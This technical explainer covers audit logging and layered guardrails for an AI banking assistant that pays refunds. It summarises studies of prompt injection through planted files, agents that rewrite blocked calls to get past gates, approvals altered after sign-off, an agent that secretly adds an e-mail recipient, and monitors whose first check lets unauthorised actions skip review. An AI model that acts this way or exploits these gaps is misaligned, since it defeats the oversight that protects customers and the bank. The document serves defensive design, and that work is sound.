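Saving first can also produce the opposite error, an event for a decision that never took effect. In the main test, 287 requests got no answer although the store contained a decision for them. Another 4,548 answers arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the product's own client software would have stopped waiting. Reordering the steps cannot fix this, because a crash can always happen between saving the event and delivering the answer. This is another reason to record decisions and payments separately. If the bank sends a second event with the same identifier when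 the payments system confirms or rejects the payment, an auditor who finds an "allow" without a second event knows to check the payments ledger.

If the enforcement point receives no response and retries a request, the store may end up with two decisions about one refund, and an auditor who adds up the entries will count 900 euros when the bank paid 450. The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the enforcement point attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. Beshane's prototype returns the original decision for an exact repeat without adding an entry, and it rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different content.

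Shaw's system also uses such a key, but Shaw read the code and found a case the key would miss. If the database saves an event but crashes before confirming it, the decision point reports a failure and the retry creates a second entry. Some software produces several events for one action even when nothing fails, as Microsoft notes about Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants. Auditors should therefore count distinct operations rather than entries.

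### When the store is unavailable

If an action has to wait until its audit event is saved, an outage of the audit store stops the action. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions on the machine where they run, requires the system to withhold an action when it cannot save the audit event. This is called failing closed, whereas a system that fails open lets the action go ahead without the event.

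The operator of Shaw's system chooses between the fail-open and fail-closed settings for each agent role. Under the fail-open setting, the client writes a *gap marker* to its own disk before the call runs, noting that the call had no decision. It delivers the marker later. Shaw tested both settings with 17,810 calls, killing the database, the decision point or a cache in three of the four test conditions. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval, and every fail-open call left a decision, a gap marker or both. When the database was down, the fail-closed role lost 199 of its 2,183 calls. The fail-open role lost none of its 1,888 calls, but 62 of them had only a gap marker.

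For the bank, refunds should fail closed, while a question about the dispute deadline can safely fail open. The product fails open by default, so a bank that wanted the guarantee for refunds would have to change the setting.

Failing closed also makes payments depend on the health of the audit store. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to every exchange with the database, the system delivered about one decision per second while clients requested 30. When the storage filled, decisions continued for a few seconds and then stopped until Shaw freed space. An attacker who can flood the store with events can therefore stop refunds, which is a reason to limit requests before they reach the decision point.

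### A decision log that can drop events

Many operators will start with the log built into their policy engine. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a log that saves each event after the engine has answered the query. The engine collects events in a buffer and periodically uploads them in compressed batches. Each event contains an identifier, the policy and its version, the input, the result and the time. If the receiving service reports an error, the engine keeps the batch and retries, waiting longer after each failure.

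Events can go missing even when nothing has crashed. The operator can set a maximum number of events per second, and the engine discards any beyond that limit. Shaw notes that it also discards the oldest events when its memory buffer is full. Operators can write *drop rules* that exclude whole classes of decision, such as permitted requests that only read data. This saves space, but an investigator may later need those reads to learn what a thief looked at before taking the money.

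An event can also arrive incomplete. Some policies fetch facts while they run, for example by calling a web service, and the engine can store the results so that somebody can repeat the decision later. If the event is too large to upload, the engine removes those results and sends the rest. If the bank's refund rule fetched the customer's daily total this way, the event would still contain the refusal but might lack the 900-euro figure that explained it. Passing the total in as an attribute avoids this.

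This design suits monitoring, where a few lost events matter little and a slow log should never delay a request. It is a poor fit for payments because a rate limit discards the most events when traffic is heaviest, which may be during an attack. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes a commercial version of the engine that can buffer events on disk, in memory or not at all. When the memory buffer is full, this version slows the sender down. A bank that uses the standard engine can have its own refund function save the event before the money moves, and treat the engine's log as a second copy.

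### Hash chains and signatures

Once an event has reached the store, the bank has to be able to show that nobody has changed it. A *hash chain* gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its fingerprint, and H is the hash function. To make the arithmetic easy, suppose H takes the previous fingerprint, multiplies it by 3, adds the amount of the refund and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 11. Someone later changes the second refund from 450 to 425 euros:

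| Entry | Original calculation | Stored fingerprint | Calculation after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow 450 | 3 × 11 + 450 = 483 | 83 | unchanged | 83 |
| 2. Allow 450 | 3 × 83 + 450 = 699 | 99 | 3 × 83 + 425 = 674 | 74 |
| 3. Deny 450 | 3 × 99 + 450 = 747 | 47 | 3 × 74 + 450 = 672 | 72 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets a fingerprint of 74 for the second entry but finds 99 in the store, so something has changed. If the editor replaces the 99 with 74, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches. To hide the change, the editor would have to rewrite every fingerprint from the edited entry to the end.

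The toy function is far too weak for real use. An editor who chose 50 euros would have got 3 × 83 + 50 = 299, which also ends in 99, and the chain would have looked untouched. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed so that nobody can find a second entry with the same fingerprint. These systems also need one fixed way of writing each entry, because an extra space would change the fingerprint.

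Even with a perfect hash function, an editor who controls the whole store can change a record, recompute every fingerprint from there to the end, and leave a consistent chain. To detect this, someone outside must hold a value that the editor cannot change. If an outside auditor had recorded the original final fingerprint, 47, they could detect the change because the rewritten chain ends in 72.

A *digital signature* gives outsiders another way to check entries. The store's operator signs an entry or a batch of entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The auditor must get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because an attacker who can replace the entries can also replace a key stored beside them. Signing in batches is fast. In Beshane's test, preparing and signing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 ms.

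Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, rank this kind of protection on four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the store accepts new entries but does not allow deletion or reordering.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: signatures let outsiders verify the entries without relying on the original system.

The higher levels still need append-only storage, because an owner who can freely rewrite the database can defeat a hash chain stored in it with the recalculation just described.

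Signing a log does not by itself make it reliable. An operator with the secret key can sign two different histories and show each to a different auditor. Beshane notes that only an outside witness, or auditors who compare what they received, would detect this. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature covers only the period after signing, so signing an old log does not expose earlier changes. A valid signature also does not show that the signed entry was true. A receipt from *CATP* ties a decision to one action and one place in the log, but it cannot prove that the host was honest or kept no other log.

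The newest entries are the least protected. If somebody deletes the third entry in the example, the fingerprints 83 and 99 remain and every check passes. Shaw's database lost the seven decisions in the same way, and all five chains passed verification. Signed checkpoints protect entries only up to the last checkpoint. In the data Shaw exported, up to several hundred recent events at a time had no checkpoint yet.

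### Events that were never written

A hash chain protects only the entries it contains, so it cannot show that the application failed to send an event. In 2025, users could keep a file's name out of the audit log by asking Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it, as Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reported. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) later found that the fault had been fixed. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reported that, also in 2025, Copilot Studio wrote no event for four kinds of change that its documentation listed as logged, including removing an assistant's login requirement.

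In both cases, researchers found the fault by performing an action and then looking for its event in the log. Finding a missing event always requires knowledge from outside the log. Shaw's checker used the clients' own lists of answers. Beshane's prototype gives each caller a signed receipt that the caller can later use to demand the matching entry.

The bank's payments ledger already provides an independent list of refunds. Every refund in it should match exactly one "allow" event. If a refund has no matching event, either the store lost the event or the payment bypassed the decision point. Refused refunds do not appear in the ledger, so to check for missing refusals the bank could compare the events with the enforcement point's own count of requests.

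Investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of what is missing. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that someone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, its score for identifying agents was only 22% to 24%, though the comparison methods scored 4% or less. The method cannot restore other missing details, such as an amount or an approval.

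### What an auditor needs to find

Complete and unaltered events can still be useless if they lack the right details. Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of *auditability*, which they derive from the parts of a finished audit verdict:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The account, transaction and amount, rather than just "refund tool called" |
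| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Events for earlier refunds, refused attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | Every fact needed to recalculate the daily total |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The customer, the assistant, any other agent involved and any approver |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Protected storage and signed entries |

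The paper defines measurements for each dimension. For action recoverability, it measures the share of actions that appear in the log separately from the share of their details that survive. Suppose the log has an entry for each of ten refunds, but each entry holds only two of the five details needed to reconstruct the payment. The first measure is 100% and the second is 40%, so an operator who reports only the first would overstate how much of the refunds can be reconstructed.

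Many logs lose context because they record only successful steps. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an e-mail, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the final e-mail, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked around a rule.

For policy checkability, the paper allows three results: the action complied with the rule, the action broke it, or the record leaves the question undecidable. The paper proves that if a rule requires a certain field, and that field is missing from every entry that could help decide the rule, the result is undecidable. For example, if the bank's events contain the amount and time of every refund but not the customer, an auditor cannot check the limit of 1,000 euros per customer per day, however many events the bank has kept.

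Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definition of a required field. In practice, a missing field does not always matter. If the bank refunded only 800 euros in total on a certain day, nobody can have exceeded the limit. But the bank cannot add a missing field afterwards, so it should check before launch that the events contain every fact each rule uses.

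Nian and colleagues cite a test of Aegis, a firewall that some of them built, to show that such records add little delay. Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of its decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 ms, and no more than 23.1 ms to 99% of them. The paper does not list forcing the record onto the disk among the steps this time covers, so the figures may not include the delay that Beshane and Shaw measured.

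Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The attack result proves very little, because even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a firewall that missed 6% of attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking them all. The attacks were instead curated, and a fixed set cannot show how the firewall would perform against someone who studies it and adapts. The test is better evidence that a system can make signed records quickly than that it stops attacks. The paper does not demonstrate a complete audit on any one system, and all its experiments use tools from the same research group.

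### Private data in the log

An event detailed enough for an auditor is also useful to a thief. The documentation of llmshieldr, a library of filters for language-model applications, warns that its audit logs can contain sensitive prompts, retrieved text and model outputs. At the bank, a log of every conversation would gather in one place any card numbers customers type, illnesses they may mention to explain missed payments, and names of people they suspect of fraud.

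The simplest protection is *masking*, which removes or replaces a sensitive value before the event leaves the application. With Open Policy Agent, the operator writes a rule that names the fields to erase or overwrite, and the engine lists those fields in the event, so an auditor can see which fields were masked but not what they contained. If the bank masked the receiving account, nobody could later check from the events that a refund went to the customer's own account. Masking by field can also miss sensitive data in unexpected places, such as a card number that a customer typed into a message.

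The bank could instead store a hash of the sensitive text, as Beshane's prototype does with prompts. If the customer later produces a copy of the conversation, the auditor can hash it and check that the text matches, but without a copy the auditor learns nothing about what the customer wrote.

Hashes also hide short values badly. The past century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone with the log can hash them all in moments and find the match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but the auditor then needs the key to check a hash.

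A hash is most useful when the bank keeps the conversation in a separate store with tighter access and puts only the hash in the chain. The bank can then delete the conversation without breaking the chain, whereas deleting an entry from the middle of the chain would break it. The event remains as proof that a particular text existed, although nobody can read that text any more.

Limiting access protects the full text without destroying it. The bank might let fraud analysts see amounts and outcomes but require a second person's permission to open a conversation. Microsoft similarly offers a separate tool for reading the transcripts behind its Copilot events. Limiting access causes delay, and an outside auditor depends on the bank to grant access. The bank should also record who opened which conversation, because people with access could misuse it.

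Deleting old events reduces the harm from a leak but limits how far back anyone can investigate. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives a retention period of up to 180 days for one set of Microsoft audit data, or up to 365 days with a higher licence. If a customer complained about a refund 14 months later, a bank with either limit would already have deleted the relevant events. Keeping everything takes storage and also carries a legal risk. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros notes that when interaction records show an assistant opening certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files.

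The law requires some logs to be kept for a minimum period, but data-protection rules require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest selective recording, redaction and hashed references, but they did not test how much of an audit's value each one preserves. The bank can test this by giving an auditor masked events and asking which of the bank's rules the auditor can still check.

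## How do the two layers work together in one interaction?

Suppose a customer disputes three card payments of 450 euros each, one after another, in a single chat with the bank's assistant. The limits are still 500 euros per refund and 1,000 euros per customer per day. All scores, times and thresholds in this example are invented.

### From the first message to the third refund

The customer signs in, writes that an unknown shop has charged them 450 euros, and adds their card number. The pattern filters replace the card number with a placeholder. A prompt-injection detector returns a score of 0.02 and the fraud validator returns 0.08, and the application stores both scores with the interaction. The decision point has no action to evaluate yet because the model has not proposed one. The customer sees only that the assistant is working.

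The model then produces a tool call to read the customer's recent transactions. The decision point receives the customer's identity from the login system and the account number from the call. It confirms that they match, allows the call and records the decision. The result includes the merchant's description of the payment. Because this description comes from outside the bank, the injection detector checks it before the model receives it, and gives it a score of 0.03.

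Next, the model proposes a refund of 450 euros. The schema check passes because the call has every required field and the amount is below 500 euros. The fraud validator reads the conversation together with the proposed call and again returns 0.08. The enforcement point holds the call and sends it to the decision point with the score. The decision point finds that the day's total is 0 euros and allows the refund. It reserves 450 euros and saves the record before it answers. The payments system pays the refund, and a second event confirms the payment. The output filters check the assistant's reply, and the customer reads that the bank has refunded 450 euros.

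The second request follows the same path, and the total rises to 900 euros.

On the third request, the per-request layer again finds nothing wrong, and the fraud score has risen only to 0.12. But the refund would bring the day's total to 1,350 euros, so the decision point denies it, saves the record and returns the reason. The enforcement point discards the call, so the payments system never receives it. The customer reads that the bank refunds at most 1,000 euros a day through the assistant.

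| Field | First refund | Second refund | Third refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:04 | 10:09 | 10:15 |
| Proposed action | 450 euros, payment A | 450 euros, payment B | 450 euros, payment C |
| Already refunded today | 0 | 450 | 900 |
| Total if allowed | 450 | 900 | 1,350 |
| Fraud score (threshold 0.80) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Policy version | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Decision | Allow | Allow | Deny |
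| Reason | Within limits | Within limits | Over 1,000 per day |
| Payment event | Paid | Paid | None |

The bank could instead set the rule for the daily limit to "escalate". The customer would then see a message that a colleague will look at the request, and the system would add another record when the clerk answered.

The third refund fails only because someone included the running total in the decision. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that such a total is easy to leave out. They tested the reference code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets a customer give an agent a spending budget. The budget covers several payments together only if the developer stores the earlier payments and passes them in. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget both go through, even if their sum exceeds it.

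### How long the checks take

A plausible time budget for the first refund, again with invented figures, might be:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Check the customer's message | 40 ms |
| Check the retrieved text | 40 ms |
| Model produces the refund call | 1,500 ms |
| Schema check and fraud score | 50 ms |
| Decision, including saving the record | 30 ms |
| Payments system | 300 ms |
| Model writes the reply | 1,500 ms |
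| Check the reply | 40 ms |
| **Total** | **3,500 ms** |

The checks and the decision take 200 of the 3,500 ms, or about 6%. The 30 ms for the decision is close to what Shaw measured at low load. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) quotes a median of 53 ms for the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against written policies and signs a record of the result.

A validator model that reasons in writing takes seven seconds per check, so a single call would triple the customer's wait. The bank therefore needs a way to reserve this check for actions that justify the delay.

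### What passes between the layers

The per-request layer passes its scores to the decision point as evidence. An experiment in *Influence Is Not Authority* shows why a score should not count as permission. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice. In one version the user supplies Alice's account number, and in the other the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same transfer both times. The researchers built 24 such pairs and scored how strongly outside text had influenced each action, as the guardrails described earlier do. In all 24 pairs, looking up the number made the harmless transfer score more like an attack. On average, this changed the score more than replacing Alice with an unauthorised recipient did.

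The same score can also justify different outcomes for different actions. *GuardianAgent* (2026), which describes a system that checks outgoing data for privacy violations, multiplies the likelihood of a violation by its severity:

R = L × S × M

L is the estimated likelihood, the severity S combines the sensitivity of the data with facts such as who will receive it, and M adjusts for how transparent the privacy policy is. The system keeps the risk R between 0 and 1. With M at 1 and a likelihood of 0.5, a message with a severity of 0.2 has a risk of 0.1, while a full list of transactions with a severity of 1 has a risk of 0.5. For sensitive data, the system also rewrites uncertain messages over a wider range of scores instead of releasing them unchanged.

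The policy determines which checks the per-request layer runs on an action and which thresholds it applies. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a validator model built for this, which returns a risk score from 0 to 100. The operator flags content that scores at least 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. An operator with labelled examples can instead choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score on them, if harmful messages are about as rare in the examples as in real traffic.

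The bank might require only pattern filters for a question about the dispute deadline, and a fraud score below 0.80 for a refund. To change the account that receives refunds, it might require a score below 0.40 and a check by the slow validator. The decision point cannot select the applicable requirement until the model has proposed an action, so it first receives the call with only the fast scores. It can then reply that the slow check is required before a decision.

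Wang tested how much such facts about an action matter in a system that chooses whether to allow the action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. The facts include where the data is going, whose account the agent is using and whether anyone can reverse the action. With them, the system chose the expected outcome in all 96 test cases and sent 29.2% of cases to review. Without them, it was right 87.5% of the time and sent 16.7% to review. Wang's company built both the system and the unpublished cases, so the perfect score means little. The drop in accuracy is more informative, because it shows that the same action can need different treatment depending on its destination.

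The history also has to include blocked attempts and retries. A model that receives a refusal often tries again with different arguments or another tool. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tested retries against a gate that keeps a list of the tools an agent may currently use. At 13 saved points in airline customer-service conversations, the researchers forced the agent to repeat a forbidden change one, three or ten times. The gate stopped all 182 retries, as well as 13 attempts to switch to another forbidden tool. The retries were scripted, so the test covers the gate's mechanics but not the ways a model might try to get around it.

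Retries can also wear down the people who approve actions. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for agents and could measure this risk in seven, none of which limited the number of approval requests in one run. Their own gateway merges duplicate requests, limits the rate of requests and locks out an agent after repeated denials. Even so, 45% to 60% of flooding attacks on it succeeded against a simulated human approver. The bank could reduce the load on its clerks by counting denied requests per customer and refusing further escalations after a set number.

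Reviewed audit events give the bank reasons to change its checks. If several merchants' descriptions contain the same planted sentence, the bank can add a pattern for it. If clerks approve nearly every refund with a fraud score just above 0.80, it can raise the threshold. If refunds for several customers go to one account, it can add the check suggested earlier, which totals refunds by receiving account. Reviewers should also read a random sample of allowed actions, because flagged events include few of the cases the system missed.

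Changing a rule centrally is fast, but the new rule can still match the wrong things. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer shared by several agents and reports tests of 30 cases involving rules added after deployment. In all six basic cases, the new rule blocked the intended action without any change to the agents. Three of the other 24 cases failed because of how the rules compared values. For example, a short number could match part of a stored phone number.

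### When the layers disagree

The third refund shows the simpler kind of disagreement between the layers. The filters find nothing, but the policy denies the refund, and that denial stands regardless of the fraud score.

In the opposite case, which is harder, the customer's first refund is within both limits but the fraud validator returns 0.91. The bank's rule sends the refund to a clerk, who may learn that the customer described a real theft in alarming words. Automatic denial would refuse a refund for every false positive, while ignoring the score would discard the only evidence of fraud.

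Disagreement between checks is most harmful when one check decides whether another runs. *Influence Is Not Authority* traced calls through AttriGuard, a guardrail that first tests whether the agent would still propose a call if outside text had less control over the agent. If it would, the call passes automatically, and if not, the call goes to further review.

| | Authorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
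|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 29.2% | 57.5% |
| Blocked overall | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The later review, the stricter check on unauthorised actions, blocked about 85% of those that reached it, compared with about 67% of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised actions never reached it, so the whole system blocked a smaller share of them than of the authorised actions. That difference could be due to chance, but the test gives no sign that AttriGuard as a whole blocks unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones, although its last check clearly does.

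The bank can avoid this problem by sending every refund call to the decision point, whatever the filters return. If a request gets a low score, the bank may skip a slow validator so that the customer doesn't have to wait, but it should always apply the rule on the daily total to refunds.

### When an answer is late or missing

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops programmers from sending confidential material to coding assistants. The filter blocks the prompt if its validator model crashes, returns something unreadable or fails to respond in time (ten seconds by default). The paper's reason is that a leak cannot be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer.

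*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes that when a safety check takes too long, the system's response should depend on the action's risk. The system blocks a high-risk action and opens an urgent audit case. It may let a lower-risk action through, but must log and escalate the action. After repeated time-outs, the whole deployment moves to a reduced mode so that one slow component does not hold up everything else.

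If the fraud score for a refund is missing, the bank's rule is to ask a clerk. The record must show that the score was missing, because a stored zero would look like a clean result. Similarly, when Shaw's system loses the cache that holds its counters, it continues to decide for roles without the strictest setting but records the affected rules as "not evaluated".

Each component's time limit also has to be shorter than that of the component waiting for it. The client software in Shaw's system waits two seconds for a decision. If the bank combined this client with a validator that had a ten-second limit, the enforcement point could time out eight seconds before the decision point detected that the validator had failed. The validator needs the shortest limit, perhaps half a second, and the enforcement point needs the longest.

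In Shaw's tests, some decisions arrived too late to be used. With the cache down, the client stopped waiting for decisions on 65 calls that were allowed to fail open, ran them and recorded that they had no decision. The decision point then recorded a decision for each one. Neither entry was false, but an auditor who counted governed and ungoverned calls separately would count these calls twice. Shaw suggests sending the client's deadline with each request, so that the decision point can refuse once the deadline has passed, but has not tested this.

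A late decision would also make the system count money that the bank never paid. Suppose the decision point allows the second refund and reserves 450 euros after the enforcement point has given up. The system then counts 900 euros for the day, although the bank has paid only 450, and would refuse the next refund of 450 euros. To prevent this, the bank should release a reservation once the payments system confirms that it will not make the payment.

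When the audit store is down, refunds have to stop. The bank should tell the customer that it cannot process refunds at the moment, not that it has rejected the claim. A short outage need not do much harm. In Shaw's tests, service returned within a median of one second after each fault ended, and within five seconds in the slowest runs.

### When the text changes after the check

When a system checks one thing and then acts on another, security researchers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, places only two papers in this category. The earlier one, *Mind the Gap* (2025), includes a countermeasure in which a language model rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state just before acting. This still relies on the agent to follow the instruction, which isn't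 necessary if a decision point reads the total itself just before it answers.

Approvals are especially exposed, because minutes or hours can pass before a person answers. Kodathala and colleagues tested whether anyone could change an action between its approval and its execution. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure in the frameworks they audited, three prevented such changes, one prevented them only partly and four did not prevent them. In two of those four, LangGraph and Agno, someone with access to the paused run could change the action's arguments, and a plain "approve" then carried out the changed action.

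Their remedy is to tie the approval to the exact call. A gateway computes a hash of the tool, all its arguments, the user and the session. The approver's phone signs that hash, and the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call. If the agent submits different arguments, the hashes differ and nothing runs. European rules for card and bank payments already work similarly, since a payer's authentication code is valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw.

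The approver must also see the real action. In one test, a user asked an agent to e-mail a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a second recipient. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the e-mail when they read the agent's own description and refused it when they read a summary that the gateway had generated from the call. Over the full set of attacks, the gateway's summary raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study involved no human approvers, so it does not show how often a bank clerk would notice the extra recipient.

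The bank's own filters can cause the same mismatch by accident. If a personal-data filter replaces an account number in a refund call that a clerk has already approved, the call no longer matches the approval. Filters that rewrite text should therefore run before the decision. If anything changes the call afterwards, the enforcement point should send it back for a new decision.

Redaction can also remove a fact that the policy needs. The decision point must compare the receiving account with the customer's own, which it cannot do if the call contains only a placeholder. The bank can solve this by keeping the real number in a protected table that the decision point can read but the model cannot.

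A refund should wait if the lookup fails. *Route Before Response* (2026) applies this principle in a customer-service system where a model proposes an action and ordered rules determine what happens to it. When the researchers disabled the component that checks whether the object of a request is on an approved list, the system treated the affected requests as unresolved instead of sending them on unchecked, which made the service less available.

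Redacting a value should not erase the record of where it came from. In a test by Chen and colleagues, an agent tried to copy a contact's phone number into a calendar note. The system removed the number and allowed the cleaned note. When the agent later put the same number into an alarm label, the system blocked it because it still had a record that the number came from the contacts list.

### Choosing what happens when a check fails

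Whether an action should fail open or fail closed depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it. For the bank, the choices might be:

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Validator unavailable | Audit store unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the dispute deadline | Mostly, with a correction | Fail open | Fail open and note the gap |
| Open a dispute case | Yes, by closing it | Fail open and review later | Fail open and note the gap |
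| Show a list of transactions | No | Fail closed | Fail closed |
| Pay a refund | Rarely | Fail closed and ask a clerk | Fail closed |
| Block a stolen card | Yes, by unblocking it | Fail open | Fail open and note the gap |

The last row is there because stopping can cause harm. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a control layer for robots, acknowledges that its fail-closed default could cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes that a robot's ordinary actions fail closed, but that the operator authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip, under a separate policy with narrow conditions. The bank's nearest equivalent is blocking a stolen card.

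*AuthGuard-R* also warns against a fallback in which the robot's controller runs the model's raw action when the authorisation component crashes. To prevent this at the bank, the refund tool has to reject any call that arrives without a valid decision.

Software can also estimate whether an action is reversible. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed change. It refuses the change if it finds none, or if the best sequence scores below 0.80 for safety. With one small model on simulated airline tasks, the average task score rose from 0.351 to 0.462. The gain is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Another method in the same test scored 0.440, so searching for an undo sequence may add little.

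### Two published designs compared

OpenAgentFlow (September 2026) sends unclear cases to progressively larger models, whereas AGATE, published the same month, uses no language model in its decisions and asks a person or refuses when a case is unclear.

OpenAgentFlow converts every proposed action, whether a tool call or a click on a screen, into one common format and passes it through up to four stages:

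1. Explicit rules allow, deny or rewrite the action, or mark it for mandatory review.
2. Further rules look for sensitive values and trace where they came from.
3. A small language model judges the actions that the rules have not settled.
4. A larger model judges the actions that remain unclear and those marked for review.

An action marked for review keeps that mark even if the small model would allow it. The larger model still has to judge the action, so a mistake by the small model cannot cancel a review that the rules require. AttriGuard lacked this protection because its first test could let an action skip the later review.

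Chen and colleagues tested the system on 1,220 recorded tool calls, of which 352 were unsafe, and compared it with the same large model judging every call:

| | Calls judged by the large model | Unsafe calls missed | Safe calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged path | 502 | 12 of 352 | 17 of 868 |
| Large model alone | 1,220 | 5 of 352 | 99 of 868 |

The staged path stopped 82 fewer safe calls but missed seven more unsafe ones. Its overall accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 91.5%. It could still be the worse choice where one missed unsafe call does more harm than a dozen needless stops. The two paths differed in both their routing and how the final model judged calls, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

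The first stage could deny the third refund immediately if the bank included the customer's daily total in the event. In a separate test, 99% of first-stage decisions took under 0.1 ms, although a system that saves its records safely would take longer.

In *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the operator issues grants outside the conversation. A grant can limit the amount per call, the total amount, the number of uses and the period of validity. The bank could give each customer a daily grant that allows up to 500 euros per refund and 1,000 euros in total. The first two refunds would use 900 euros, and the third would exceed the remaining 100. AGATE would then prompt for approval. If nobody was present to give it, the system would deny the refund and keep the request for an operator to review later.

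The result depends on the configuration. If the bank also listed the refund tool as generally allowed, the third refund would count as authorised even though the grant had run out. Each grant also has its own total, so three separately approved refunds of 450 euros could add up to 1,350 euros. By default, a person's approval of an exact call lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses, which is too many for a payment. A separate ledger requires another approval when an action repeats, but it might also require one for the customer's legitimate second refund if it grouped refunds by receiving account.

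One of the AGATE scenarios closely resembles the bank's situation. An agent had to refund two orders if a standing authorisation existed, and a planted file falsely claimed that the user had approved such refunds indefinitely. AGATE denied the refund because no tools had been declared as allowed and text in a file cannot create a grant. In another scenario, a similar file claimed permission to delete e-mail permanently. AGATE blocked the first attempt because the call contained text copied from an untrusted source. The model then rewrote the arguments, and a simulated deletion went through.

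AGATE's checks on copied text also interfere with ordinary work. Six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios triggered at least one denial, and five of the eight denials came from legitimate reuse of a file's content. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result. AGATE's protection also depends on the agent software around it. On OpenCode, one of the three platforms, the tested connection could record a violation but not stop the action.

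The two designs fit the division of work suggested earlier, in which fixed rules enforce the bank's limits and a model checks for signs of fraud. If the bank used both, AGATE's rules would make a late-night refund over the limit wait for a clerk, while a small refund request with a suspicious story would go to OpenAgentFlow's larger model first.

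## How much protection do the combined layers add?

When the bank uses both layers, a harmful request does damage only if both let it through. How often that happens depends on each layer's miss rate and on whether the two layers miss the same requests. As before, all figures for the bank are invented for illustration.

### Multiplying the miss rates

For two checks on the same requests,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

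Suppose one check misses 10% of harmful requests and another misses 20%. If the second also misses 20% of the requests that the first missed, together they miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. But requests that got past one check are probably harder to detect than average. If the second check misses 60% of them, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. The second check can still miss 20% overall if it misses a smaller share of the requests that the first one caught.

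The two separate miss rates therefore show only that the combined rate is somewhere between 0 and 10%. To calculate it, the bank also needs the correlation ρ between the two checks' misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With rates of 10% and 20%, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of ρ = 1/3 raises the result from 2% to 6%.

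Yang (2026) measured this overlap in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate was a set of 174 regular expressions, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

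The judge in the first row missed 59 dangerous actions. The rules missed 7 of those (12%), close to their overall miss rate, while a second judge missed 29 (49%). Both judges were Claude models, but using another company's model did not help much. A DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other.

The result for the rules is encouraging but limited. Yang found no correlation between the layers' misses but could not establish independence, and the result rests on only seven joint misses. The rules also had an advantage because their developers had tuned or patched them on most of the test cases. They missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in those cases, but 53% in a separate set on cloud services and similar systems. Even if its misses are fully independent, a layer with a 53% miss rate lets through about half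 of what the other layer misses. On risky shell scripts from another research team, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about midway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible.

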